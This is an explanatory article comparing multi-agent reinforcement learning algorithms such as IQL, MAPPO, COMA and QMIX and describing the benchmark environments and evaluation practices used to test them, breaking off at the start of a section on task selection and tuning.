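# Benchmark comparisons of multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms

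## Which algorithms are being compared, and how do they work?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. The agents might be robots fetching shelves in a warehouse or soldiers in a video game, each with its own controller. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which training algorithm will do best on a given problem, so they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks. They train teams of agents with each algorithm under the same rules and compare the rewards the teams collect.

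*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares nine algorithms, all adapted from methods built for a single learner. They fall into three families: independent learning, centralised policy gradients and value decomposition. Other researchers use the same families as baselines and as building blocks for more complex methods, so a reader who knows how these nine work can follow most of the later comparisons.

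### From one learner to a team

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one agent acts in an environment that moves in discrete steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent picks an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may assign probabilities to several of them. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Training usually works with a discounted version,

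$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these definitions, and the multi-agent algorithms inherit them.

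The standard formal model for a team that shares one reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine components. Four are sets: the $n$ agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, and the observations each agent can receive. All agents act at the same time, and their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that this action moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ gives a single number for the whole team. The observation function $O$ gives the probability of each combination of private observations after the move. The last two components are the horizon (the number of steps in an episode) and the discount factor $\gamma$,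 though in practice a model uses only one of them.

The agents do not observe the state, so each agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends only on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Some implementations drop the history and use a feed-forward policy, which reacts only to the latest observation. Others use a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries memory from step to step. A purely reactive policy can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory, as Amato points out, though it does no worse when past observations hold no useful information.

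The model can be solved exactly only in tiny cases. In a five-step task with two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, each agent can meet 31 different observation histories, counting the empty one at the start. A deterministic policy assigns an action to every history, so there are $2^{31}$ policies per agent, about two billion, and some $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best pair grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Amato, no known learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum under partial observability. All nine algorithms are therefore approximations, which is a large part of why people compare them by experiment.

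### Why learning together is hard

Suppose one warehouse robot learns to take the left aisle because its partner always takes the right. If the partner then changes its route, everything the first robot has learned about the left aisle is out of date, although the warehouse is the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, write it as an inequality:

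$$P(s' \mid s, a, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_N').$$

When any teammate's policy changes, the probabilities of the outcomes that follow an agent's action in a given state generally change too. Proofs that single-agent Q-learning converges assume that these probabilities stay fixed.

The shared reward also makes credit assignment difficult, because every agent receives the same reward whether it contributed or not. Informative trials quickly become rarer as the team grows. If $N$ agents each choose randomly between two actions, and a reward arrives only when all of them pick the first, a trial is informative with probability $0.5^N$. That is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to argue that policy gradients, which estimate the direction of improvement from sampled trials, become unreliable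 in larger teams.

Partial observability makes both problems worse. An agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its view, and it will then tend to credit whatever it was doing itself. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards "spurious" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*.

One way to try to avoid these problems is to treat the team as a single agent, but this multiplies the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Sequence models, a later design, reduce this problem by choosing the agents' actions one after another. A single controller also needs every agent's observations while the team is acting, which a Dec-POMDP rules out. This approach can also lead to what Sunehag and colleagues call the lazy agent problem. For example, in a two-player football team rewarded for goals,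 the weaker player's shots lower the team's average result, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

### Independent learning

The simplest approach is to run a single-agent algorithm separately for each agent and let it treat the teammates as part of the environment.

Independent Q-learning (IQL) does this with Q-learning, a method that estimates action values and acts on the highest. After agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ at history $h_i$, receives the team reward $r$ and arrives at the longer history $h_i'$, the algorithm forms a target

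$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_i', a')$$

and moves its old estimate some way towards it:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,].$$

If the old estimate is 4, the reward 1, the discount factor 0.9 and the best next estimate 5, the target is 5.5. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate rises to 4.15. In the deep version, a neural network computes $Q_i$, and training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target. A target network and a replay buffer keep training stable. The target network, an older copy of the main network, computes the estimates inside $y$, so the target does not shift at every update. The replay buffer stores past steps, and training draws random samples from it. During training, the agent also sometimes takes a random action to explore.

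IQL would be ordinary Q-learning in a partially observable world if the teammates' policies were fixed, but those policies change during training, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Even accurate individual values would not always be enough for agents to coordinate, as Amato shows with a small example. Suppose two agents earn the full reward if both choose left or both choose right, and less if they differ. Left and right then have the same value for each agent, so the pair can't use their individual values to settle on the same choice.

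Independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) learns a policy directly. It has two parts for each agent: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value $V$ of the agent's current history. After each step the algorithm computes

$$\hat{A} = r + \gamma V(h_i') - V(h_i).$$

This is an estimate of the advantage, the amount by which the action turned out better than the critic's expectation. The algorithm then changes the actor's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

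$$\hat{A}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i),$$

which makes the action more probable if $\hat{A}$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting $V(h_i)$ leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and reduces its noise. The single-agent original, A2C, is a synchronous form of the method that Mnih and colleagues introduced. They ran many copies of the environment in parallel, so that each update averages over varied situations and needs no replay buffer. They also added a bonus for randomness in the policy, to stop it from settling too early on one course of action.

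Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) has the same two parts and a more cautious update. Its source is the single-agent algorithm PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed so that several rounds of training could safely use one batch of experience. Repeating the plain policy-gradient update on the same batch often changes the policy far too much. PPO tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of each action taken,

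$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)},$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.40 when the agent took it. If the action turned out well, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.48. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability increases the objective only down to 0.32. The formula takes a minimum so that the full penalty still applies when an update mistakenly lowers a good action's probability, and the next round raises it again. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not strictly prevent one.

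In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) applied this objective to each agent separately, using the team reward and a critic that takes only that agent's observations. They estimated the advantage from a weighted sum of one-step errors over a stretch of the episode and also clipped the critic's changes.

### Centralised policy gradients

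Most training takes place in a simulator, where the training program can access all the agents' observations and actions, and often the full state. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) allows training to use any of this information, but each trained policy must act only on its own agent's observations. Actor-critic methods fit CTDE easily because the critic is needed only during training. It can therefore take joint information as input, while each actor uses only its own agent's observations.

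MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ whose inputs are the actions of all agents and some joint information $\mathbf{x}$, in the simplest case everyone's observations. This is a direct reply to non-stationarity. Once the input includes every agent's action, the probability of the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced those actions, and it stays the same while the policies change. The critic learns by a Q-learning-style target, in which slowly updated copies of all the policies supply the next actions. Each actor $\mu_i$ is deterministic, meaning that it outputs one action, and its parameters $\theta_i$ follow the gradient

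$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right].$$

The critic gives the direction in which a small change to agent $i$'s action would raise the expected return, and the actor shifts its output in that direction.

Many benchmark tasks have only discrete actions, such as "load" or "turn left", which can't be changed by a small amount the way a steering angle can. MADDPG handles them with the Gumbel-Softmax method. The actor produces a score for each action, and the method adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to one. The resulting vector has most of its weight on one action and varies smoothly with the actor's parameters, so the derivative exists. However, the gradient is for a smoothed approximation of the real choice. MADDPG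 gives each agent its own critic because it was also designed for competitive games, but a team with a shared reward can use a single critic. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the algorithm as no longer widely used, although many of its successors also have a centralised critic.

MAA2C is a plainer use of the same idea. It keeps IA2C's update and replaces the local critic with one that estimates the value of the whole state, $V(s)$. Every agent's actor then follows

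$$\left(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Some papers call this method Central-V. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the naive way to use a central critic and criticizes how it assigns credit, since the bracketed term is the same for every agent. If one robot makes a good move while another blunders, both receive the same feedback on that step, and only averaging over many episodes distinguishes the good move from the bad one.

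Their own algorithm, COMA, gives each agent a different verdict. Its critic estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the value of the joint action. To judge agent $i$, COMA holds the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed and compares what happened with the average over everything that agent $i$ might have done instead:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

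The sum is the counterfactual baseline. Suppose two robots must lift a crate together and the partner is lifting. The critic estimates a value of 10 if the first robot also lifts and 2 if it waits. Under its current policy, the first robot lifts a quarter of the time, so the baseline is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 2 = 4$. Lifting therefore has an advantage of 6 and waiting has an advantage of −2. Because the baseline does not depend on which action the first robot took, subtracting it adds no bias to the gradient. COMA's network also doesn't need a separate output for every joint action. It takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, which means 10 outputs instead of 100,000 in the earlier example. The method depends on the critic's estimates being right, including those for actions the agent rarely takes.

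MAPPO combines the central state value of MAA2C with PPO's clipped objective. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) distinguish MAPPO from IPPO only by the value function's input, which is global information in MAPPO and local observations in IPPO. When a simulator provides no global state, they join all the agents' observations and use that instead. Comparing MAPPO with IPPO therefore isolates the effect of a central critic, as does comparing MAA2C with IA2C.

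### Value decomposition

A Q-learning agent acts by picking the action with the highest $Q$, so it must be able to compute $Q$ from its own history. A central critic does not help directly, because Q-learning has no separate actor for the critic to train. Value decomposition methods learn a team value $Q_{tot}$ made up of individual values that each agent can compute from its own history.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced, use a plain sum:

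$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Training fits the sum, $Q_{tot}$, to the usual Q-learning target, computed from the team reward, and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network. No agent has its own reward, so the $Q_i$ are trained only to add up to the right total and are not, strictly speaking, estimates of a return. At execution, each agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$. These separate choices also maximise $Q_{tot}$, because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. The decomposition can be exact if the reward splits into one part per agent, with each part depending only on what that agent observes and does. Otherwise it is an approximation.

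QMIX starts from the observation that addition is more restrictive than it needs to be. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, require only that the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Under this condition, the joint action that maximises $Q_{tot}$ is still the one in which each agent maximises its own $Q_i$. The algorithm can therefore find the maximum in its training target by checking each agent's actions separately. With five agents and ten actions each, it checks 50 values instead of 100,000.

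A small neural network, the mixing network, takes the individual values as inputs and outputs $Q_{tot}$. Its weights must be non-negative, which is enough to guarantee the condition, but its additive terms can have either sign. The weights are the absolute values of outputs from further networks, called hypernetworks, which take the full state as input. If the state entered the mixing network alongside the individual values, the team value could only rise with it as well. As an input to the hypernetworks, the state can change the mixture in any way, so one agent's value might count heavily in one situation and hardly at all in another. VDN does not use the state. All of QMIX's networks, including the individual ones, train on the same squared error as VDN. QMIX can represent every team value that VDN can and many more, but it cannot exactly represent those in which an agent's best action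 depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

### Stored experience and shared networks

Two further distinctions cut across the families. The first is which data an algorithm can learn from. An on-policy method learns only from data generated by its current policy. The actor-critic update above is on-policy because it averages over the actions that the current policy chooses, and data from an older policy would give the wrong average. An off-policy method can also reuse old data from a replay buffer. The Q-learning target allows this because it uses the best next action according to current estimates, regardless of what the agent did next.

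Off-policy methods thus learn more from each simulated step. In a team, however, reusing stored steps has a drawback, because they reflect how the teammates used to behave. IQL cannot correct for this, whereas MADDPG's critic at least takes the teammates' recorded actions as input. PPO keeps no buffer of older experience and is usually classified as on-policy, but Yu and colleagues note that it applies an off-policy correction, the probability ratio, when it reuses a batch. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, A2C-based methods make one pass over each batch and PPO-based methods make several.

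Parameter sharing means that all agents use a single network, trained on every agent's experience, instead of each having its own. The usual way to let the agents behave differently is to add an identity label to the input, a list of zeros with a single one in that agent's position. When agents' observations differ in length, Papoudakis and colleagues pad the shorter ones with zeros. They caution that one network can become a bottleneck for agents that need very different behaviour. Sunehag and colleagues favoured sharing because it prevents one agent from learning to idle while another works, unless their labels or histories differ.

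Parameter sharing also makes the word "independent" ambiguous. When IPPO agents share one network, it trains on the whole team's experience, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that their method is centralised in this one respect. Amato classes parameter sharing as CTDE. Benchmark papers mostly follow Foerster and colleagues, who call a learner independent if its value function takes only its own agent's information as input, and the table below uses the same definition.

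| Algorithm | Family | What it learns | Separate policy network | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Independent learning | Action value from the agent's own history | No | Off-policy |
| IA2C | Independent learning | Policy, and value of the agent's own history | Yes | On-policy |
| IPPO | Independent learning | As IA2C, with clipped updates | Yes | On-policy |
| MADDPG | Centralised policy gradient | Deterministic policy, and action value from all observations and actions | Yes | Off-policy |
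| COMA | Centralised policy gradient | Policy, and joint action value with a counterfactual baseline | Yes | On-policy |
| MAA2C | Centralised policy gradient | Policy, and value of the full state | Yes | On-policy |
| MAPPO | Centralised policy gradient | As MAA2C, with clipped updates | Yes | On-policy |
| VDN | Value decomposition | Individual values that add up to the team value | No | Off-policy |
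| QMIX | Value decomposition | Individual values that a state-dependent network mixes into the team value | No | Off-policy |

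## What do the benchmark tasks ask the agents to do?

Papoudakis and colleagues ran their nine algorithms on 25 tasks. A task is one fixed configuration of an environment, the simulator that the agents act in. Six tasks are tiny matrix games, four come from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, five from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, seven from Level-Based Foraging and three from the Multi-Robot Warehouse. In every task, all agents receive the same reward. They chose environments that each make one particular difficulty hard to avoid, so a low score gives some hint of what an algorithm lacks.

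### Matrix games

A matrix game has no map and no movement. Two agents each pick one of three actions at the same moment, and a table gives the reward that both receive. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, proposed the two games used here. This is the climbing game, with the first agent's actions in the rows and the second agent's in the columns:

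| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best result is 11, when the first agent plays C and the second plays A. Learners tend to miss it because both actions score badly on average when the agents start at random. The first agent averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it drifts towards A. The second averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, so it drifts towards C. This combination gives 5. The second agent then finds that B gives 6 against A, and the first finds that B gives 7 against B.

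The agents stop at (B, B). If only the first agent switches, it gets 6 or −30, and if only the second switches, it gets −30 or 0. This makes (B, B) a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither agent gains by changing alone. The pair worth 11 is also an equilibrium, but to reach it from (B, B) both agents must switch in the same round. Occasional experiments by the second agent don't help much either. If it mixes A and B, C becomes the first agent's best action only when the second agent plays A more than about 77% of the time.

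In the penalty game the agents can earn 10 in two different ways, and a number $k$, zero or negative, punishes them for mixing the two up:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |

Against a random partner, A and C each earn $(10+k)/3$ on average, while B earns 0.67. With $k=0$, A and C earn more than B from the start, so the agents are not drawn to B. With $k=-25$, A and C average −5, and with $k=-100$ they average −30, so both agents settle on B and earn 2. Papoudakis and colleagues used five values of $k$, from 0 down to −100 in steps of 25, for a total of six tasks including the climbing game.

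An episode lasts 25 rounds, and the agents see the same observation in every round. Making the safe choice in every round therefore yields a return of 175 out of a possible 275 in the climbing game, and 50 out of a possible 250 in the penalty game.

### Multi-Agent Particle Environment

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a flat, continuous world containing round agents and fixed landmarks. An episode in the 2021 comparison lasts 25 steps. At each step, a mobile agent stays put or moves left, right, up or down. The reward is dense, meaning agents get useful feedback at almost every step. Papoudakis and colleagues chose MPE to test how algorithms handle non-stationarity, since the value of a move depends heavily on what teammates do at the same time.

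In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that can't move has to direct a listener to a goal, which is one of three landmarks. The speaker sees only the goal's colour and sends one of three symbols. The listener sees its own velocity, the relative positions of the landmarks and the latest symbol, but not which landmark is the goal. Both agents receive the negative of the listener's distance to the goal as their reward. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so the agents have to invent a code. The listener can instead ignore the messages and go to the middle of the three landmarks, which is never very far from the goal. Lowe and colleagues saw listeners do this under several single-agent algorithms. They suspected that the learning signal was too inconsistent, because a speaker that sends the right symbol still gets a poor reward if the listener moves the wrong way.

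Spread has three agents and three landmarks, and no agent is assigned to a particular landmark. Each agent sees its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. The reward is the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent, minus a penalty for any collisions. If those distances are 0, 0.3 and 0.9, the reward without collisions is −1.2. A second agent on the same landmark doesn't improve the reward, so the agents have to divide up the landmarks without communicating. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) includes versions with four, five and eight agents.

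The other two tasks began as competitive games. In Adversary, two teammates and an opponent all try to reach a goal, but only the teammates know which of two landmarks it is. The team's reward rises as its nearest member gets closer to the goal and as the opponent gets farther away. If both teammates rush to the goal, the opponent can follow them, so a good team covers both landmarks to hide which one is the goal. In Predator-Prey, which the results tables list as Tag, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles and earn a reward whenever one of them touches it. All the agents see one another's relative positions, and the predators also see the prey's velocity. Because the prey is faster, chasing it in a line doesn't work well, and the predators need to cut it off.

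To make Adversary and Tag cooperative, Papoudakis and colleagues first trained all the agents, opponents included, with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes. They then froze the opponent's policy and used it in every later run. Because the frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment, the remaining agents face an ordinary Dec-POMDP. A score in either task therefore measures how well a team does against one particular opponent, with whatever weaknesses it has.

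### Level-Based Foraging

Level-Based Foraging (LBF) takes place on a square grid scattered with food. Each agent and food item has a level, which is a small whole number. At each step, an agent stays still, moves one square north, south, east or west, or tries to load (pick up) food from a neighbouring square. Loading succeeds only if the levels of the agents trying to load the item at that step add up to at least the item's level. A level-2 agent can load a level-2 item alone but needs a partner's help with a level-3 item. The default setup in the *lb-foraging* repository on GitHub gives agents levels of up to 3 and ends an episode after 50 steps.

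The observation is a list of triplets, each giving the horizontal position, vertical position and level of one food item or agent. In some tasks, an agent sees the whole grid. In others, it sees only a few squares in each direction, and the triplet (−1, −1, 0) replaces anything out of range or already collected.

Task names pack all of this into a short code. In *2s-8x8-3p-2f*:

- *2s* means that each agent sees two squares in every direction, a 5-by-5 window. If this part is missing, agents see everything.
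- *8x8* is the size of the grid.
- *3p* is the number of agents ("players").
- *2f* is the number of food items.

Papoudakis and colleagues put the sight code after the food count and add a final *c* to the names of cooperative tasks, in which every item requires all agents to load it together. Papadopoulos and colleagues omit that marker from their results tables, but the full names in their appendix all contain "coop". Their *2s-8x8-3p-2f* is therefore much harder than its name suggests when compared with the 2021 task *10x10-3p-3f-2s*, where agents can collect some items without the whole team.

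The cooperative rule makes rewards much rarer as the team grows. If the whole team is already standing around an item and each agent picks one of its six actions at random, two agents load together once in 36 steps on average, and three agents once in 216. They also have to reach the same item first. None of the algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues tested in 2021 learned the cooperative version with three or more agents. They advised against using it with more than four, but the 2025 suite has cooperative tasks with five, seven and eight. Only four agents fit around an item, one on each side of its square, so in those tasks an item presumably needs a large group rather than every agent.

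When a group loads an item, agent $i$ in the group receives

$$r_i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{(\text{sum of all food levels}) \times (\text{sum of the loading agents' levels})}.$$

For example, an episode might have two items, of levels 3 and 2, and two agents, of levels 1 and 2. If the agents load the level-3 item together, the level-1 agent receives $3 \times 1 / (5 \times 3) = 0.2$ and the level-2 agent receives $3 \times 2 / (5 \times 3) = 0.4$. If the level-2 agent then collects the level-2 item alone, it receives another $2 \times 2 / (5 \times 2) = 0.4$. The rewards in a completed episode always add up to 1.

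This formula makes LBF partly competitive, because an agent gains by taking food before the others do. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction from the group that released both simulators, describes it as a mixed game for that reason. The comparisons remove the competition by adding the individual rewards into one shared reward. EPyMARL, the software that Papoudakis and colleagues built for their study, does this automatically, according to its guide, *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the first item gives the team 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The agents' levels cancel out of the sum, which leaves the item's level divided by the total level of all the food. An LBF return of 0.6 means that the team collected 60% of the food, weighted by level. Sharing the reward also introduces the credit assignment problem.

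### Multi-Robot Warehouse

The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is also a grid, with blocks of shelves separated by corridors and delivery points along the bottom edge. At any time, some shelves are requested. A robot has to find one of them, drive underneath, lift it and carry it to a delivery point, where the team earns a reward of 1. The simulator immediately requests another shelf at random, so the number of open requests stays the same. The robot can't fetch another shelf until it has returned the delivered one to an empty storage place, which earns no reward. An episode lasts 500 steps by default.

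A robot has four useful actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload. An empty robot can drive under shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the corridors, where robots can block one another. If two robots try to enter the same square, the simulator gives priority to the one that is also blocking others. Otherwise, it picks one arbitrarily.

Each robot observes its own position, its direction and whether it is carrying a shelf. For each square in the 3-by-3 block around it, it also observes whether there is a robot, which way that robot faces, whether there is a shelf, and whether that shelf is requested. It observes nothing else, so it can't locate a requested shelf until it is next to it. In the layout that Papoudakis and colleagues describe, each observation contains 71 numbers, most of them zero, compared with 15 in an LBF task with three agents and two items.

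The standard maps are tiny, small, medium and large. The package documentation on PyPI, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, lists the tiny map as 10 by 11 squares and the small one as 10 by 20, but Papoudakis and colleagues list them as 11 by 11 and 11 by 20. Task names such as *tiny-4ag-hard* give the map, the number of robots and the difficulty. With $N$ robots, there are $N$ open requests at normal difficulty, $2N$ at easy and $N/2$ at hard, so in *tiny-2ag-hard* two robots search for a single shelf. The 2021 comparison used the normal setting on Tiny 2p, Tiny 4p and Small 4p, where the number before *p* is the number of robots. The 2025 comparison used the hard versions of the same three tasks.

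RWARE is the clearest case of sparse reward among these environments. The reward is zero on almost every step and arrives only after a long correct sequence of actions. At the start of training, robots move more or less at random. To get a reward, one of them must reach a requested shelf, choose "load" while underneath it, reach the corridor without choosing "load" again (which would put the shelf back), and then carry the shelf to a delivery point. If this takes 20 actions, the chance of producing one particular sequence from four equally likely choices is $4^{-20}$, about one in a trillion. Many different sequences would work, so the real odds are far better, but they are still poor, and they get worse with a larger map or fewer requests. A robot gets no reward for carrying the right shelf most of the way, so an algorithm has no rewards to learn from until a robot happens to complete a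 delivery.

### StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, built SMAC from the video game StarCraft II. SMAC keeps only short battles, without the economy or base-building. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. An agent sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot at those within 6. It can't tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy. Because every enemy is a separate target, an agent has between 7 and 70 actions, depending on the scenario. Papoudakis and colleagues see SMAC's main difficulties as the large action space and judging the state of a battle from a partial view.

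Some SMAC scenarios are named after the armies in them. In *3s5z*, three Stalkers (ranged fighters) and five Zealots (melee fighters) face an identical force. In *3s_vs_5z*, three Stalkers face five Zealots and can win only by kiting, which means retreating just out of reach and shooting as the enemy follows. In *corridor*, six Zealots must block a narrow passage against 24 small, fast Zerglings. *MMM2* gives the enemy one more Marauder and one more Marine than the team has, although the 2021 paper calls it symmetric. Each of the 14 scenarios ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a loss.

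SMAC's default reward is dense. The team earns points for damage as it happens, and *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) lists bonuses of 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Users can rescale these values, so returns are comparable only between studies with the same settings. A sparse option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the dense reward, a team can collect many points for damage and still lose, so returns and win rates can differ. Most SMAC papers report the share of battles won, but Papoudakis and colleagues mainly report returns because that is what the algorithms are trained to maximise.

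### Other environments

Later comparisons add several more tasks. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, put up to three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the sparse setting, in which the only reward is 20 points for a correct soup. Their three layouts are a cramped room, a kitchen that puts each cook in a separate area, and a ring-shaped corridor with the work stations far apart.

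In Pressure Plate, agents move through a row of locked rooms. In each room, a particular agent has to stand on a plate to hold the door open for the rest, until the last agent reaches a treasure chest. Papadopoulos and colleagues class the reward as sparse, but the returns they report are large negative numbers, so the agents evidently receive penalties long before any of them reaches the chest.

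PettingZoo is a library of multi-agent games, and the 2025 study used three whose observations are images. In Pistonball, a row of pistons rises and falls to roll a ball to the left wall, and the agents are rewarded when the ball moves left. In Cooperative Pong, two differently shaped paddles try to keep a ball in play, with a reward of about 0.11 per step and a penalty of 10 for missing it. In Entombed Cooperative, two players descend through a changing maze and receive a reward for getting past each section. A pretrained image-recognition network with fixed weights turns each image into 512 numbers, which the agents learn from.

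Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to give. Google Research Football is a simulated football match in which the agents control players against scripted bots. Its basic reward comes from goals, which are rare, and an optional extra reward comes from moving the ball towards the opposing goal.

### Simulation speed

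Learning algorithms need millions of steps, so the speed of a simulator limits how many runs a research group can complete. Papoudakis and colleagues timed 10,000 random steps of every task on one thread of a laptop processor. A matrix game took 0.008 milliseconds per step, LBF 0.12 to 0.26, MPE 0.09 to 0.49, RWARE 0.45 to 0.80 and SMAC 0.78 to 2.49. At those rates, ten million steps take about 20 minutes in the smallest LBF task, an hour and a quarter in RWARE's Tiny 2p and almost seven hours in SMAC's *corridor*, not counting the time spent on learning. In RWARE, the time per step depends on the number of robots and hardly at all on the map, with Tiny 4p and Small 4p running at nearly the same speed. Newer versions of RWARE and LBF, such as InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment* and *Level-Based Foraging Environment*, use JAX, a library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors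 and similar chips.

The table below compares the environments. Team sizes count only the agents that learn. Unless marked otherwise, sizes for the first five environments are the ones used in the 2021 comparison.

| Environment | What an agent observes | Reward | Team size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | A constant signal; nothing is hidden | Dense | 2 | Safe but inferior equilibria |
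| MPE | Everything, except in Speaker-Listener | Dense | 2–3 (up to 8 in 2025) | Teammates' changing behaviour |
| SMAC | Units within a radius of 9 | Dense by default | 2–10 | Many actions, partial view |
| LBF | The whole grid or a window around the agent | Fairly sparse | 2–4 (up to 8 in 2025) | Acting together at the right moment |
| RWARE | A 3-by-3 block of squares | Very sparse | 2–4 | Finding any reward at all |
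| Overcooked | The whole kitchen | Sparse | 2 | Dividing work in a tight space |
| Pressure Plate | A window around the agent | Classed as sparse | 4 or 6 | Opening rooms in the right order |
| PettingZoo games | Images | Dense in Pistonball and Pong, sparser in Entombed | 2 (10 in Pistonball) | Learning from pictures |
| Hanabi | All hands except its own | Points for cards played correctly | 2–5 | Inferring what a hint implies |
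| Google Research Football | Players and ball | Sparse, with an optional dense extra | Up to 11 | Long build-up to a goal |

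## How is a fair comparison run?

Algorithms can rank differently on the same tasks depending on how long researchers train them, how many times they repeat the training and how they combine the scores. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 published papers and found little agreement on these choices. They proposed a set of defaults, most of which come from research on single agents. The 2021 comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues predates this protocol, and the 2025 comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues departs from it in several places, so readers need to know which rules each one followed.

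### Tasks and tuning

Researchers should fix the list of tasks before they see any results, so that they can't keep only the tasks that suit their own method. Gorsane and colleagues propose that the designers of each environment name a compulsory minimum set of tasks. They also recommend testing on more than one environment and including the best published method of the same kind as a baseline.

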